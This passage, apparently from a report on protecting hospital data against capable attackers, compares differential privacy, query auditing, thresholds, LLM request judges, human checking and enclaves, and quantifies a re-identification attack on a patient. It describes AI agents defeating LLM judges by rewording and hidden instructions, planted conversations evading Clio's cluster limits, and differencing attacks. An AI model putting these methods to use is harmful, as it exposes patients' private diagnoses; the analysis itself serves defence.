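| Mechanism | Protection that holds against any attacker | What a more capable attacker can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The limit set by the total ε | Errors in the code, or separate budgets for each account |
| Fixed list of permitted answers | The maximum number of bits per answer | Freedom to choose the questions |
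| Auditing of exact sums | No exact value can follow from the logged answers alone | Outside knowledge, pooled accounts and estimates within a range |
| Minimum group sizes and rounding | None in general | Trackers, differencing and planted records |
| Language models that judge requests or summaries | None | Rewording, hidden instructions and details that seem harmless |
| Human output checking | None | Too many results to check, and data hidden in ordinary-looking ones |
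| Secure enclaves | None | Flaws in hardware or software, and side channels |
| Computing on encrypted data | None in general, but most methods rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly | Errors in the code, and whatever the result reveals |

Differential privacy offers the clearest protection against future attackers because its proof holds regardless of their intelligence, computing power or auxiliary information. Creţu and colleagues tested this protection by running QuerySnout against a system that added Laplace noise and stopped answering when the privacy budget ran out. They also proved which attack is the best possible.

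The best attack on Dana uses the whole budget on one query, which counts the 34-year-old dentists from district 7 who have the diagnosis. The true answer is 0 or 1, so the attacker guesses that she has it if the noisy answer is above 0.5. The guess is wrong only if the noise moves the answer by more than 0.5 in the wrong direction, which happens with probability ½e^(−ε/2). The table assumes the attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana has the diagnosis. QuerySnout's figures are for an attacker who has similar records to practise on.

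| Total ε | Best possible attack | QuerySnout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.4% | Not tested |
| 1 | 69.7% | 63% to 64% |
| 5 | 95.9% | 94% to 95% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 99% |

When ε is 1, a perfect attacker would do only about six percentage points better than a program from 2022. No future model can be right more than 69.7% of the time, even with many copies working together, provided that the privacy budget covers them all. When ε is 10, the older program is already almost always right, so the attacker hardly needs a capable agent.

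The theorem limits only what the hospital's answers add to an attacker's knowledge. If an agent finds a post in which Dana describes her treatment, the attacker may be almost certain of her diagnosis before sending a query. The limit itself fails if the agent finds a flaw in the code that adds the noise.

Query auditing is more vulnerable to agents that can search. An agent may find one patient's length of stay online and subtract it from a sum that passes the row test to get another patient's exact stay. No amount of computing power can extract that stay from such sums alone.

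QuerySnout has already defeated thresholds and small amounts of noise, and planted conversations have gotten around Clio's minimum cluster size. An attacker doesn't need a stronger agent for such attacks, but one would make them easier to run and repeat.

An agent can compare every table it has already received and request the one that would complete a set of equations. To spot this, a human checker would have to search the same tables for the same combination, with far less time for each request. Software can help with the arithmetic, but the hospital then depends on that software being at least as good as the attacker's agent at finding combinations.

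How much an agent can do against an enclave depends largely on its access to the server. It cannot carry out the physical attacks without a person's help. The software attacks require control over the server, which the research group's agent would not normally have. An agent working for the cloud company might have that control, and an outside agent could gain it by breaking into the company's systems.
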